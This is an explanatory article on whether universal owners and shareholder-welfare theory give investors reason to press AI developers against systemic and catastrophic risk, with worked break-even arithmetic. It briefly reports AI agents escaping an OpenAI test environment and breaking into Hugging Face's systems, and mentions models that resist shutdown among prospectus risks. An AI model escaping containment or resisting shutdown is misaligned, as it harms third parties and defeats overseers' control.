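# Universal owners and shareholder welfare as reasons for AI firms to avoid systemic risk

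## How shareholders come to bear risks they cannot diversify away

A universal owner is an investor with holdings so large and diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. The usual examples are big public pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds such as Norway's). Some writers on corporate governance argue that these investors have a financial reason to oppose reckless development of artificial intelligence (AI), because damage that one developer does to other companies lowers the value of the investors' other holdings. Other writers dispute nearly every step of this argument. The dispute involves ordinary features of share ownership, most of them decades older than the AI industry.

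### Shares and diversification

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Holders of common stock, the usual kind, can vote at shareholder meetings and receive dividends, the part of its profit that a company pays out, according to the American securities regulator's introductory page *Stocks*. If the company goes bankrupt, bondholders are paid first, then holders of preferred stock (which usually carries no vote), and common stockholders divide whatever remains, which may be nothing. Company law in most countries limits shareholders' liability to the money they invested, so if a company does more damage than its assets and insurance can cover, the victims or the state bear the excess. Voting power is not always proportional to the money invested. At the AI developer Anthropic, a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, according to the commentator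 Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the prospectus that a company files before listing in the United States).

Some events, such as a product fault or a lost lawsuit, move one company's share price. Others, such as a recession or a war, move nearly all share prices at once. Suppose, for simplicity, that each share's return is the sum of a market part *m*, which is the same for every company, and a company part *e*, which is unrelated from one company to the next. An investor who puts equal amounts into *n* companies earns *m* plus the average of the *n* company parts. Good and bad luck offset each other in that average, so if each company part has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of *s*, the average has a standard deviation of only *s*/√*n*.

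In *Capitalist Manifesto*, the law professor Booth (2022) says that holding shares in thirty companies removes about 80% of company-specific risk and holding shares in 500 removes about 95%, which matches the square-root rule. If each share's annual return has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points from company-specific risk and 15 from market risk, the total standard deviation is about 30 points for one share, 15.7 for a portfolio of thirty, and 15.0 for a portfolio of 500. Diversifying in this way does not reduce the investor's expected return.

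The remaining 15 points come from *m*, and buying shares in more companies does not reduce them. Economists call this systematic risk. According to the regulator's page, large company stocks as a group have lost money in about one year out of three. Investors accept this risk because they expect a higher return in exchange. They can't expect a higher return for company-specific risk, since anyone can get rid of it by buying shares in more companies.

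### From the saver to the company

Few savers pick shares themselves. An Australian nurse's employer, for example, pays into a pension fund for her under superannuation, the country's compulsory pension system. The fund is an asset owner, the body whose money is invested. It may hire an asset manager, a firm such as BlackRock or Vanguard that invests other people's money for a fee, to buy shares in hundreds or thousands of companies. Dividends and price gains pass through the fund to the nurse, less fees, but the votes usually don't. The asset manager casts them unless the pension fund has kept that right, and the nurse may never learn how they were cast.

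Marta Khomyn, a finance lecturer at Adelaide University, wrote in CNA's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) that Australians held nearly A$1 trillion in American shares at the end of 2025, through pension funds, other managed funds and their own accounts.

Much of the world's pension money is invested in index funds. An index is a list of companies with a weight for each. The best known, the S&P 500, covers about 500 of the largest American companies, which by Booth's count make up more than 80% of the value of the American market. An index fund copies the list, holding each company in proportion to its market value, the combined price of all its shares. Because the manager does not need to study individual companies and trades very little, the fees are low.

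A manager who picks shares can sell a company that looks reckless, but an index fund manager has promised investors the index and must keep holding whatever is in it. Booth thinks that spending the fund's money on research into single companies would breach the manager's duty. The manager is left with stewardship, which means using votes, meetings and public pressure to influence companies the fund cannot sell. Index funds also add new companies automatically. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Evan LeFlore of the campaign group Better Markets pointed out in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* that anyone with a broad index fund would probably own part of the company within weeks, without having decided to buy it.

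Fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of someone who manages another person's money or affairs to act loyally and carefully in that person's interest. Pension trustees, fund managers and company directors all owe it, though to different people. For those who invest on behalf of others, it ordinarily includes a duty to diversify. The law thus steers savers towards bearing almost no risk except what they share with everyone else.

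### Systematic, systemic and catastrophic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads through a whole system, as when the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 froze lending among banks around the world. It differs from systematic risk, which need not involve any failure. For example, a rise in interest rates can push down most share prices while every company stays in business. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or all of humanity, up to extinction. A severe pandemic would fall into all three categories. A bank panic that ended within a week would be systemic but probably far from catastrophic.

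An externality is a cost or benefit that a company's activity brings to others, and that the company neither pays for nor earns from. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, imposes a cost on the fishery downstream. The universal-owner argument starts from the premise that some market-wide risk begins as externalities of companies the investor already owns, whereas finance textbooks mostly treat such risk as coming from outside. Khomyn describes AI safety in similar terms, writing that each laboratory bears only a fraction of the cost of getting safety wrong and captures the rewards of moving fast.

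### Why a developer that slows down alone pays for it

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Observers describe them as racing because customers and investors reward whoever currently has the best model. The lead does not last. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and freely downloadable models trailed proprietary ones by only about four months. A developer that stopped for half a year would therefore keep paying for chips and servers, then return with an outdated product to face cheaper rivals. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum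 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back. American developers and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" for its decision to stop promising precautions that it would take whatever other developers did. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This conclusion suits a company that wants to continue, and it depends on the careful developer really being more careful. The argument also doesn't reduce the danger. Axios'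 *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

Developers sometimes pause on their own. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a more general pause unless the industry slows down together, though the company will let outside evaluators in.

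### A fall in AI shares and harm done by AI

Investors who worry about AI in their pensions often fear a crash, with good reason. Khomyn estimates that about 44% of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does, and that six companies (Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Micron and AMD) supplied 57% of the index's gains from April 2026 to the time she wrote. If the AI-dependent part halved in value and nothing else moved, the fund would lose 22%. Holding many of these companies offers little protection, because the square-root rule assumes that their separate fortunes are unrelated, but they are all betting on demand for the same technology.

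Investors usually turn to bonds for safety, but bonds have the same problem. When Khomyn wrote, AI companies had issued about $466 billion of them in 2026, more than four times the previous year's pace. Each borrower may look sound by itself, but credit ratings do not allow for many borrowers defaulting together. The companies are also one another's shareholders, suppliers and customers. Google and Amazon, for example, own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. Yeni Şafak reported that the International Monetary Fund feared disappointing profits would bring falling share prices, bad debts and lost revenue all at once. That would be a systemic event in the financial sense. A milder version of the same risk appeared straight after Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, the shares soared and then, within days, fell below the price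 at which the company had sold them.

The AI systems may work safely in all of this, but they earn less than shareholders hoped. Some of the shareholders' loss is a gain for customers, who get cheap AI.

Large-scale harm done by AI systems can fall on people who own no AI shares, or no shares at all. Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The possibilities it covers include criminals using models to develop weapons and models that resist being shut down. The break-in at Hugging Face was tiny by comparison, but it also involved one company's system damaging another company.

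An investor who fears disappointing profits can sell AI shares and bonds and put the money elsewhere, though they would miss the gains if the technology succeeds. Selling would not protect them from a catastrophe, which would strike the farms, shops and power stations in the rest of their portfolio, along with their own job, home and perhaps life. Mowshowitz makes this point when comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, noting that both would perform identically if the company's technology killed everyone.

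An investor who tries to protect a portfolio against one of these two dangers may increase the other. Very capable AI makes disappointing profits less likely but, in the view of many who work on AI safety, makes large-scale harm more likely. Slower development could reduce that harm but also lower share prices.

Harm from AI and a market crash are not wholly separate risks, since the harm can also cause a crash. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that Anthropic had warned prospective shareholders about a serious incident involving any developer's AI. Such an incident could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business, even if its own models had not caused it. Because a prospectus is meant to tell buyers what might reduce the value of the company's shares, it covers harm to everyone else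 only where that harm leads to lawsuits, lost reputation or new rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren also linked the two subjects when she criticised the listing, mentioning in a single sentence existential risk and the threat to Americans' retirement savings if the share sale went badly.

The debate over whether investors should want restraint from AI developers is about harm done by AI systems. A fall in AI share prices comes up mainly as part of the cost of slowing down.

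### Four positions

Proponents of the universal-owner argument hold that broadly diversified investors should press AI developers for restraint, because these investors lose more from the damage a reckless developer does to the rest of the economy than they gain from its success. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that companies should serve their shareholders' welfare, which includes whatever shareholders care about besides money, and not just market value. Defenders of the single-firm rule answer that directors should run each company for its shareholders as investors in that company, and leave harm to outsiders to legislators and regulators. Other writers agree that diversified investors consider their whole portfolios but expect this to speed up AI, because owners of the entire economy stand to profit when machines replace paid labour.

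## The universal-owner argument for restraint

### Origins in the 1990s

The American shareholder activist Robert Monks and Nell Minow wrote about universal owners in *Watching the Watchers*, their 1996 book on corporate governance. Urwin's *Pension Funds as Universal Owners* (2011) credits them with coining the term. They observed that a pension fund can take an interest in pollution, vocational education and the retraining of workers. The owner of a single company would reject spending on such things because it puts the company at a disadvantage against its rivals.

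Early in the twentieth century, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described American companies whose owners had lost control to the managers. By the 1990s, pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions that invest for other people together owned more than half the shares of the 1,000 largest American companies, according to Hawley and Williams (1997), in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism*. They expanded their argument in a 2000 book, *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*, which the law professor Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, describes as sketching an agenda for giving universal owners a growing role in public policy.

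Hansen and Lott (1996), in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers*, used economic theory to reach a conclusion similar to Monks and Minow's. If companies impose externalities on one another, diversified shareholders want them to maximise the value of the whole portfolio rather than their own individual value. In the case of the polluted river, suppose that dumping waste saves the factory $10 million a year and costs the fishery $15 million. A shareholder who owns shares only in the factory wants the dumping to continue. A shareholder with 1% of each company gains $100,000 from the factory but loses $150,000 on the fishery, and so wants the dumping to stop even if they don't care about the river.

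Hansen and Lott's argument covers any externality through which one company's actions change the value of another, including those that work through prices. This means the theory's implications are worse for the public than the river example suggests. A price cut that wins customers from a rival helps one company at the other's expense, so an investor who owns both would rather neither cut its prices. Competition lawyers call this the problem of common ownership. A diversified owner of several AI developers would therefore have two reasons to want them to race less: slower racing might make a disaster less likely, and it might also let them charge more.

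The harm done by one company reaches the rest of a portfolio through costs such as clean-up, higher insurance premiums, taxes and more expensive supplies, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Universal Owners*. Sometimes the company that caused the harm pays for it. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the market at one point valued the damage to BP at around half the company's worth, as Urwin recounts, so even shareholders who own only BP have good reason to want safer wells. The universal-owner argument matters most when the company pays for little or none of the harm, either because the law does not hold it responsible or because the damage exceeds everything it owns.

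Urwin reports an estimate of these unpaid costs by Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of investors backed by the United Nations. It put the environmental costs imposed by the 3,000 largest listed companies in 2008 at about $2.15 trillion, equal to 6.7% of their revenue. Greenhouse gases, priced at $85 a ton, made up two thirds of the total, so halving that price would reduce the total to about $1.4 trillion. The estimate covers the cost to everybody, and investors bear only some of it. Urwin found few funds acting on the idea in 2011, and one reason he gives is that they had trouble expressing and checking the financial case.

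### Gordon's systematic stewardship

Gordon makes a narrower case than the early writers. He starts from modern portfolio theory, on which index funds are based. Because diversification already removes company-specific risk, he argues, an index fund manager who works to improve one company is wasting effort. If Burger King runs its restaurants better, it will mostly take customers from McDonald's, so a fund that holds both gains little. Gordon would leave that work to hedge funds, which buy large stakes in a few companies and press them to change. He thinks index fund managers should use their influence to reduce systematic risk.

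Gordon calls this systematic stewardship, and it can mean accepting lower profits at some companies. Suppose activist investors want a very large bank to take bigger risks to raise its share price. An index fund that looked only at the bank might vote with them. Gordon thinks the fund should also consider how the bank's failure would affect the fund's other holdings, and that it may be right to back the cautious management. He sees such a vote as serving the financial interests of the fund's investors rather than as a sacrifice for society, because an economy-wide crisis would cost them more than the bank could earn them.

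Fund managers also have their own reason to avoid systemic risk. They usually charge a percentage of the money they manage, so a crash shrinks their income even if every competitor does just as badly. This incentive is weak in practice because the percentage is so small. Gordon treats an annual fee of 0.1% as on the high side for an index fund. At that rate, a manager who saves investors $1 billion earns an extra $1 million a year, which must cover the research and argument that produced the saving.

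Gordon proposes correspondingly modest methods. Managers should support rules that make companies disclose how they add to a shared risk and how exposed they are to it. They should mostly respond to other shareholders' proposals, though they can announce principles in advance or say what kind of proposal they would support. This approach, which Gordon calls "leading from behind", keeps costs down and avoids the political hostility that large financial institutions attract in the United States. It also reduces the legal danger from common ownership, since the best defence of a fund that owns all the competitors in an industry is that it has no channel for directing how they operate. In his view, reducing economy-wide risk differs from softening competition because it protects employees and consumers as well as shareholders.

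Gordon doubts that universal owners could stand in for governments. People who invest in a fund have interests besides their portfolios. The wealthy own most shares, so a portfolio can do well while people who own none are worse off. Much of the economy consists of private companies that are not in any index, and governments will not hand their power to fund managers. Within these limits, he proposes systematic stewardship for risks that damage portfolios by damaging the whole economy.

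He names three such risks, of which climate change is the strongest case. He cites a 2017 estimate in *Science* that each degree Celsius of warming costs 1.2% of GDP. Four degrees would then cost 4.8%, more than the 4.3% that the American economy lost in the recession after 2007. The damage may also arrive suddenly, because ocean currents and ice sheets can change abruptly once warming passes some unknown threshold.

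Gordon's second target is financial stability. The S&P 500 fell 57% between October 2007 and March 2009, and shareholders lost nearly $8 trillion. Once lenders could not tell which banks were solvent, even sound banks stopped lending and hoarded cash, and businesses unconnected to the original losses could not borrow. He thinks shareholders helped bring this about. They had pressed managers to raise the return on each bank's capital, and pay packages heavy in share options rewarded managers for taking risks. Their behaviour might have been sensible for the owner of a single bank, but it was a mistake for anyone who also owned the rest of the market.

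Gordon's third case, social stability, is more tentative. Diversified investors prefer each company to concentrate on one business. A conglomerate can use one division's profits to carry another through a bad year, but a specialised company is more likely to cut jobs. Shareholders can absorb a company's failure because they own hundreds of others, while its employees lose their only job. If enough people resent this, they may support unrest or hasty regulation that lowers the value of the whole portfolio. Gordon suggests that a fund could therefore back managers who avoid layoffs. However, the link between one company's layoffs and a political backlash is indirect and hard to trace, and he has argued elsewhere that social insurance would deal with the problem better than changes to corporate governance.

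### Condon's calculation for the oil companies

In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, the legal scholar Condon (2021) estimated how cutting oil companies' emissions would affect the value of the asset manager BlackRock's portfolio. She assumed that BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to each cut emissions by 40%, and that each company's share price falls by 20% as a result. BlackRock's holdings would lose $6.3 billion. To estimate the benefit, she used the economist William Nordhaus's model, which links emissions to warming and warming to lost output. She compared the usual path of emissions with one in which 1% of the world's industrial emissions are removed each year until 2100. She then added up the difference in damage over 100 years, discounted at 7% a year. BlackRock's share of the avoided damage came to $9.7 billion, so the intervention would leave its portfolio $3.4 billion better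 off.

Condon's 7% discount rate is cautious. At that rate, a dollar of damage in fifty years counts as about three cents today, compared with 23 cents at 3%, so a lower rate would make the intervention look much better. But the calculation assumes that the cut in emissions lasts. Gordon cites an objection by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that other producers, including state-owned oil companies, might pump the oil that Exxon left in the ground. If they replaced more than about 35% of the cut, and the benefit shrank in proportion, BlackRock's clients would lose money. Condon calls the example an oversimplification, since a full answer would require modelling supply and demand for oil.

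She also thinks the theory explains what large investors were already doing. Index funds should care little about any one company's share price, yet they were among the most vocal in demanding that oil companies disclose climate risks. Investors with concentrated holdings gave such proposals less support, although they would have benefited most if the proposals were good for the company. Both facts are consistent with investors protecting their whole portfolios, but also with a simpler explanation, favoured by the law professor Michal Barzuza and her co-authors, that index funds vote this way to attract younger savers who care about social issues. If so, the funds will vote this way only as long as those savers care about such issues.

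Managing for the whole portfolio instead of one company also makes some investors worse off. Condon notes that an asset manager customarily casts the votes of all its funds the same way. An investor in an energy fund would therefore lose money on a policy that benefits investors in the same manager's broad index fund. The same would happen to investors in a technology fund if the manager pressed AI developers to slow down. A pension fund that pays all its members from one pool does not have this conflict.

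### Alexander and the controlling shareholder

Frederick Alexander is the chief executive of The Shareholder Commons, a group that campaigns for diversified investors to defend their portfolios against individual companies. He and his colleagues declared 2021 "Year One of the Universal Owner". Alexander's *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* explains a shareholder's suit against Meta's directors and extends the argument from voting to the duties that directors owe. He argues that a company can enrich itself while making most of its shareholders poorer, because those shareholders also own the businesses that suffer when public health or political order deteriorates. He does not claim that directors owe duties to users or the public, or that Meta's conduct hurt its own profits.

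Alexander defends this as a more faithful version of the usual rule that companies serve shareholders. People normally justify that rule by saying that it encourages investors to supply the risky capital new businesses need and directs the pursuit of profit towards things society wants. Alexander replies that investors supply risky capital because diversification protects them from the failure of any one company, and a rule that lets one company damage all the others weakens that protection. Profit also stops being a guide to what society wants once a company earns it by pushing costs onto everyone else.

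Alexander also describes who benefits from recklessness in AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds shares that carry ten votes each, and nearly all his wealth is in the company. If Meta earned an extra $10 billion in a way that cost other companies $50 billion, he would come out ahead and an index fund would not. Directors and senior managers have a milder form of this conflict, because Meta requires them to own its shares and gives them more every year. These practices normally count as good governance, since they make managers care about the share price. Alexander thinks they also make managers indifferent to the other companies their shareholders own. Founders who hold most of an AI developer's votes and have most of their money in it are in Zuckerberg's position.

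### The break-even probability

Condon states the general condition for an investor to act: its share of the cost of preventing a harm must be lower than its share of the benefit. The same reasoning can be turned round to show when an owner would want a developer to take a risk. Suppose that an AI developer could skip a safety measure. Let *G* be the resulting rise in the developer's value, and *s* the owner's share of that gain. Let *p* be the added chance of a disaster, *L* the total loss if the disaster happens, and *k* the owner's share of that loss. An owner who cares only about expected wealth favours skipping the measure only if

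*s* × *G* > *p* × *k* × *L*

The two sides are equal when *p* = (*s* × *G*) / (*k* × *L*), which is the break-even probability. If *p* is higher, the step has a negative expected value for that owner.

The figures in this example are invented. A developer worth $1 trillion can gain $100 billion by skipping a safety measure. A disaster would wipe out $30 trillion of a $150 trillion world share market, including the developer's entire value. The loss would also include the $100 billion gain.

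A founder who owns 10% of the developer and nothing else gains $10 billion if all goes well, and in a disaster loses both that gain and the original $100 billion stake. The founder's break-even probability of disaster is therefore 10/110, or about 9%. It is the same for a founder with 5% or 50%, because the size of the stake cancels out. An investor who owns 1% of every listed company gains $1 billion from the developer and loses $301 billion in a disaster, which gives a break-even probability of about 0.33%. If the harm outside the share market is five times the loss within it, the public at large loses $180 trillion in a disaster, and the break-even probability falls to about 0.06%.

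| Whose interests | Gain ($ billion) | Loss in a disaster ($ billion) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the developer's shares, nothing else | 100 | 1,100 | 9.1% |
| The whole share market | 100 | 30,100 | 0.33% |
| The public, inside and outside the market | 100 | 180,100 | 0.06% |
| The whole share market except the developer | 0 | 29,000 | 0 |

If skipping the measure adds a 1% chance of disaster, the founder with a 10% stake expects to gain $8.9 billion. The investor with 1% of the market expects to lose $2 billion, and the public expects to lose $1.7 trillion. They disagree about skipping the measure because they own different things, even though they all agree on the facts and the odds and want to make as much money as possible.

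By the same arithmetic, a universal owner's interest falls short of the public's. At an added risk of 0.1%, a universal owner would approve the step because it raises the expected value of the whole share market by $70 billion, even though it costs the public $80 billion.

The last row of the table covers a diversified investor with no stake in the developer. This investor receives none of the gain, so *s* and the break-even probability are both zero, and any added chance of disaster is a loss. Many pension savers were close to this position while the leading developers were private companies. A fund with 0.1% of the developer and 1% of everything else would have a break-even probability of about 0.03%. When a developer lists its shares and index funds buy them, savers acquire votes but also a share of the gains from taking risks, so their break-even probability rises towards 0.33%.

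The calculation simplifies by treating a dollar as worth the same to someone who is rich and to someone who has just been ruined. Economists often assume instead that equal percentage losses hurt equally, so that falling from $100 billion to $50 billion is as bad as falling from $2 billion to $1 billion. Suppose the founder with a 10% stake also has $1 billion in ordinary savings, a fifth of which would vanish in the disaster. On that assumption the founder's break-even falls from 9% to about 1.9%, while the whole-market investor's falls only from 0.33% to 0.30%. Founders may be more careful than the simple formula implies, since a disaster would cost them nearly everything. Gordon notes that diversified shareholders usually want managers to take more business risk, because the failure of one company hardly matters to them. The universal-owner argument for caution therefore applies only to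 failures that spread to other companies.

The formula also leaves out gains to other companies, which people who expect investors to favour faster automation rely on. If the step added $200 billion to the value of the developer's customers and suppliers, the whole-market figure would rise to about 1%, and the break-even for the investor with no stake in the developer would no longer be zero.

Racing between developers has the opposite effect, lowering the universal owner's break-even risk. Suppose that $80 billion of the developer's $100 billion gain comes from customers who leave its listed competitors. The founder gains as much as before, but the owner of the whole market is only $20 billion better off, so its break-even falls to about 0.07%. This is the Burger King case with an added risk of disaster. Much of the reward for releasing a new model first may come from competitors in this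 way, since a few months' lead mainly determines which company makes the sale. The universal owner would then bear more risk while its holdings mostly took sales from one another.

### Whether AI fits Gordon's criteria

AI is not one of Gordon's three proposed targets, but his tests for a suitable target can be applied to it. The risk must be able to damage the economy as a whole, and making share prices move together is not enough. Only the worst possible outcomes of AI meet this test. An AI system that disabled power grids or payment networks would hurt nearly every company in a portfolio, but copyright claims or a faulty chatbot would not. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 harmed one company. A slump in AI shares that spread through the companies' debts would count as a threat to financial stability, which is already one of Gordon's targets.

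Gordon gives special weight to risks that could strike suddenly. He draws on economic research into rare disasters, which suggests that the possibility of a collapse keeps share prices lower because investors demand a higher return for bearing the risk. On this view, a fund that made the disaster less likely would benefit its investors straight away through higher prices, even if the disaster never came. An AI catastrophe would be sudden enough to fit this argument, but it is much less clear whether investors have allowed for it in share prices. If they have not, reducing the danger will not raise prices until they do.

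The risk must also come from something that companies do and that investors can influence. Gordon excludes education and infrastructure, although they affect every portfolio, because governments make most of the decisions. Companies decide when to release an AI model and how much to test it first, so these decisions are a proper subject for shareholders. Shareholders' influence over a particular developer depends on whether they own voting shares in it and whether the founders can outvote them.

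The argument fits AI least well on measurement. Fund managers must be able to assess a risk before they can weigh profits against it, and Gordon believes they can build the models needed for the risks he has in mind. Condon could run a well-known climate model twice, but no comparable standard model turns a developer's decision to shorten its safety testing into a probability of disaster and an amount of lost output. In the invented example, the conclusion depended on whether the added chance was nearer 0.03% or 3%, and no fund manager can tell those apart with confidence. Urwin compares some spending against environmental risk to Pascal's wager, in which a person pays for insurance without knowing whether it is needed. That reasoning can justify modest spending, but it could also support almost any level of caution. Voting for disclosure avoids part of the difficulty, because a fund does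 not need its own estimate of the danger to ask developers to publish test results and report accidents.

Gordon also asks how closely one company's conduct is tied to the shared risk. A single bank can start a financial crisis, as Lehman Brothers did, so a fund that restrains one very large bank removes a danger. No single oil company can cause a climate shock, and restraining one achieves little unless others follow. An AI developer is like the bank in its power to do harm, since one badly controlled system might be enough to cause a disaster, but like the oil company in how little a fund achieves by restraining it alone. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance is about 4.9%. Persuading one of them to eliminate its risk lowers the combined chance only to about 3.9%, and the reduction is smaller if the others speed up to take its customers.

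For climate change, Gordon answers that a fund can apply one policy to every company in an industry, and that managers who see shareholders win a vote at one company often change course at others. That answer should also apply to AI developers that are listed or that depend on listed companies for money and computing power, but it would not apply to a developer controlled by a foreign government. A fund that presses every American developer to slow down would also come close to conduct that worries competition lawyers, because it would be asking competitors to hold back together.

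## The argument from shareholder welfare

The universal-owner argument is based only on financial returns, so an owner of the whole share market could approve a risk that left the public worse off. Oliver Hart of Harvard and Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago doubt that money is all shareholders want. If they are right, a company can make its shareholders richer and still act against their interests.

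### Friedman's advice and where it breaks down

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1970 that a company executive is an employee of the owners and should follow their wishes, which will generally be to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. On this view, owners who want to do good can use their dividends, and governments can deal with pollution. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that executives work for the shareholders, but argue that shareholders are ordinary people who buy electric cars and pay extra for fair trade coffee. If someone would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution, Hart and Zingales see no reason why that person would want a company they part-own to refuse to do the same.

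Friedman's advice is sound for charity. Shareholders can give $1 million to a hospital as easily as their company can, so the company may as well pay them the money and let each decide. The advice works whenever shareholders can undo a company's harm separately, for no more than the company would pay to avoid it, but often they can't. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines, the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders could spend the profits on campaigns for gun control, but that might achieve less than not selling the magazines. Individuals also can't buy something that undoes the harm from an oil well. In cases like these the profit and the harm are inseparable, and a shareholder who minds the harm may prefer a lower profit.

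Friedman's followers can still say that governments should handle the harm. Hart and Zingales agree that maximising profit would be the right goal if laws made companies bear the full cost of the damage they do. They don't think laws come close to this, least of all for global harms that require many governments to cooperate. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) also reject the idea that profit is a neutral default goal for shareholders. Although restraint costs money to shareholders who care only about returns, pursuing profit makes shareholders who care about the damage worse off.

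### A model with one weight

In the 2017 model a company chooses between a clean technology and a dirty one. The dirty one earns more but does damage *D* to people who are not shareholders. Each shareholder puts a weight λ on the welfare of others, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone who counts other people's losses as heavily as their own. A shareholder votes for the clean technology if

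λ × *D* > dirty profit − clean profit

Suppose the clean technology earns $100 million, and the dirty one earns $150 million but does $60 million of damage. A shareholder then votes for the clean one only if the weight λ is above 50/60, or about 83%. This threshold is high because the damage is only slightly larger than the extra profit. If the damage were $500 million, the threshold would be 10%.

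The same formula applies to charity. If a company gives up $50 million of profit to do $50 million of good, the weight would have to exceed 100% for a shareholder to vote for it, so nobody does. Friedman's conclusion therefore holds in the special case where the company is no better at doing good than its shareholders are.

The model also assumes that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. Someone may vote against selling tobacco to children but still pay full price for tobacco shares, because buying them doesn't change what the company does. When people vote, they vote as if theirs were the deciding vote, since otherwise it has no effect.

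### Amoral drift

This narrow sense of responsibility leaves a clean company open to takeover. Suppose the company in the example has chosen the clean technology, so its shares are worth $100 million in total. A buyer who cares only about money offers to buy them at a price that values the company at $120 million. He promises to pay even if too few shareholders sell to give him control. He also announces that if he does get control, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price equivalent to $110 million. Then he will switch to the dirty technology and collect $150 million.

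A small shareholder who dislikes pollution will still sell. If the bid fails, she has sold for 120 what she can buy back for 100. If it succeeds, she gets 120 instead of 110. Her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she hardly feels responsible for it. Every other shareholder reasons the same way, so the buyer makes $30 million even if most of them would have voted against him.

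Nobody has the same incentive to clean up a dirty company, because the buyer would have to pay $150 million for a company worth $100 million once it was clean. Hart and Zingales call the resulting tendency amoral drift. Boards that would like to keep their companies clean make them dirty to avoid a takeover, and listed companies end up giving less weight to the harm they do than their own shareholders would want.

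The result depends on what people think they are morally required to do. Someone who acted as she would want every shareholder to act would compare the extra $20 million with λ times the $60 million of damage, and would refuse to sell if her λ were above one third. Hart and Zingales set this case aside. They argue that such people would never leave a shared cost to others or overcharge for a used car, so most of economics would need rewriting.

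Hostile takeovers are now rare in the United States. Court rulings in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, make it hard for bidders to threaten holdouts with a lower price. Boards can also adopt a "poison pill", which in practice forces a bidder to win a shareholder vote. Hart and Zingales think that this has weakened amoral drift, and that it persists mainly because directors and fund managers believe the law requires them to maximise share value. Martin Shkreli cited such a duty when his company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales reply that he could easily have refused to raise it on the ground that the damage to the company's reputation would be disastrous, as it proved to be.

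AI developers may drift for other reasons. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, credits the law professor Roberto Tallarita with first applying the idea to AI companies. At OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private at the time, the danger came less from ordinary shareholders than from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and technology suppliers with large stakes in future profits. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from staff and from Microsoft, an investor that also supplied computing power, soon brought him back. This episode fits the theory, but employees may have trusted Altman more than the board, so it is weak evidence that money was the motive.

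### Letting shareholders vote

A founder who wants to keep a company clean can retain extra votes, write a mission into its charter or install a board that chooses its own successors. Hart and Zingales have doubts about all three. Courts would struggle to enforce a mission statement, and a board that nobody can remove may be incompetent. OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless relied on such arrangements. The Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter object that the companies raise money from people who want profit and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of it to give up. In their paper's abstract, published on LexBlog, they say that only Ben & Jerry's, while Unilever owned it, had tried such an arrangement before, and that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

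Hart and Zingales prefer to require directors to put important policy questions to a shareholder vote. The company will then be clean whenever the median shareholder has a high enough λ. Voting does not favour the dirty side as takeovers do, because each shareholder decides what the company should do rather than whether to accept a good price.

Their 2022 paper deals with the practical difficulties. Most people own shares through funds, and nobody can study the ballots of 500 companies. A fund could let its investors direct its votes, as BlackRock had begun to do with its largest clients, and smaller investors could pick from ready-made voting guidelines. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises funds on how to vote, already sold six specialised sets, including one for Catholic investors and one focused on climate. A fund could also poll its investors and vote accordingly,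 or a manager could offer several versions of the same index fund with different voting policies. A "light green" fund might support any proposal that cuts carbon emissions for less than $100 a ton, and a "dark green" one might go up to $200.

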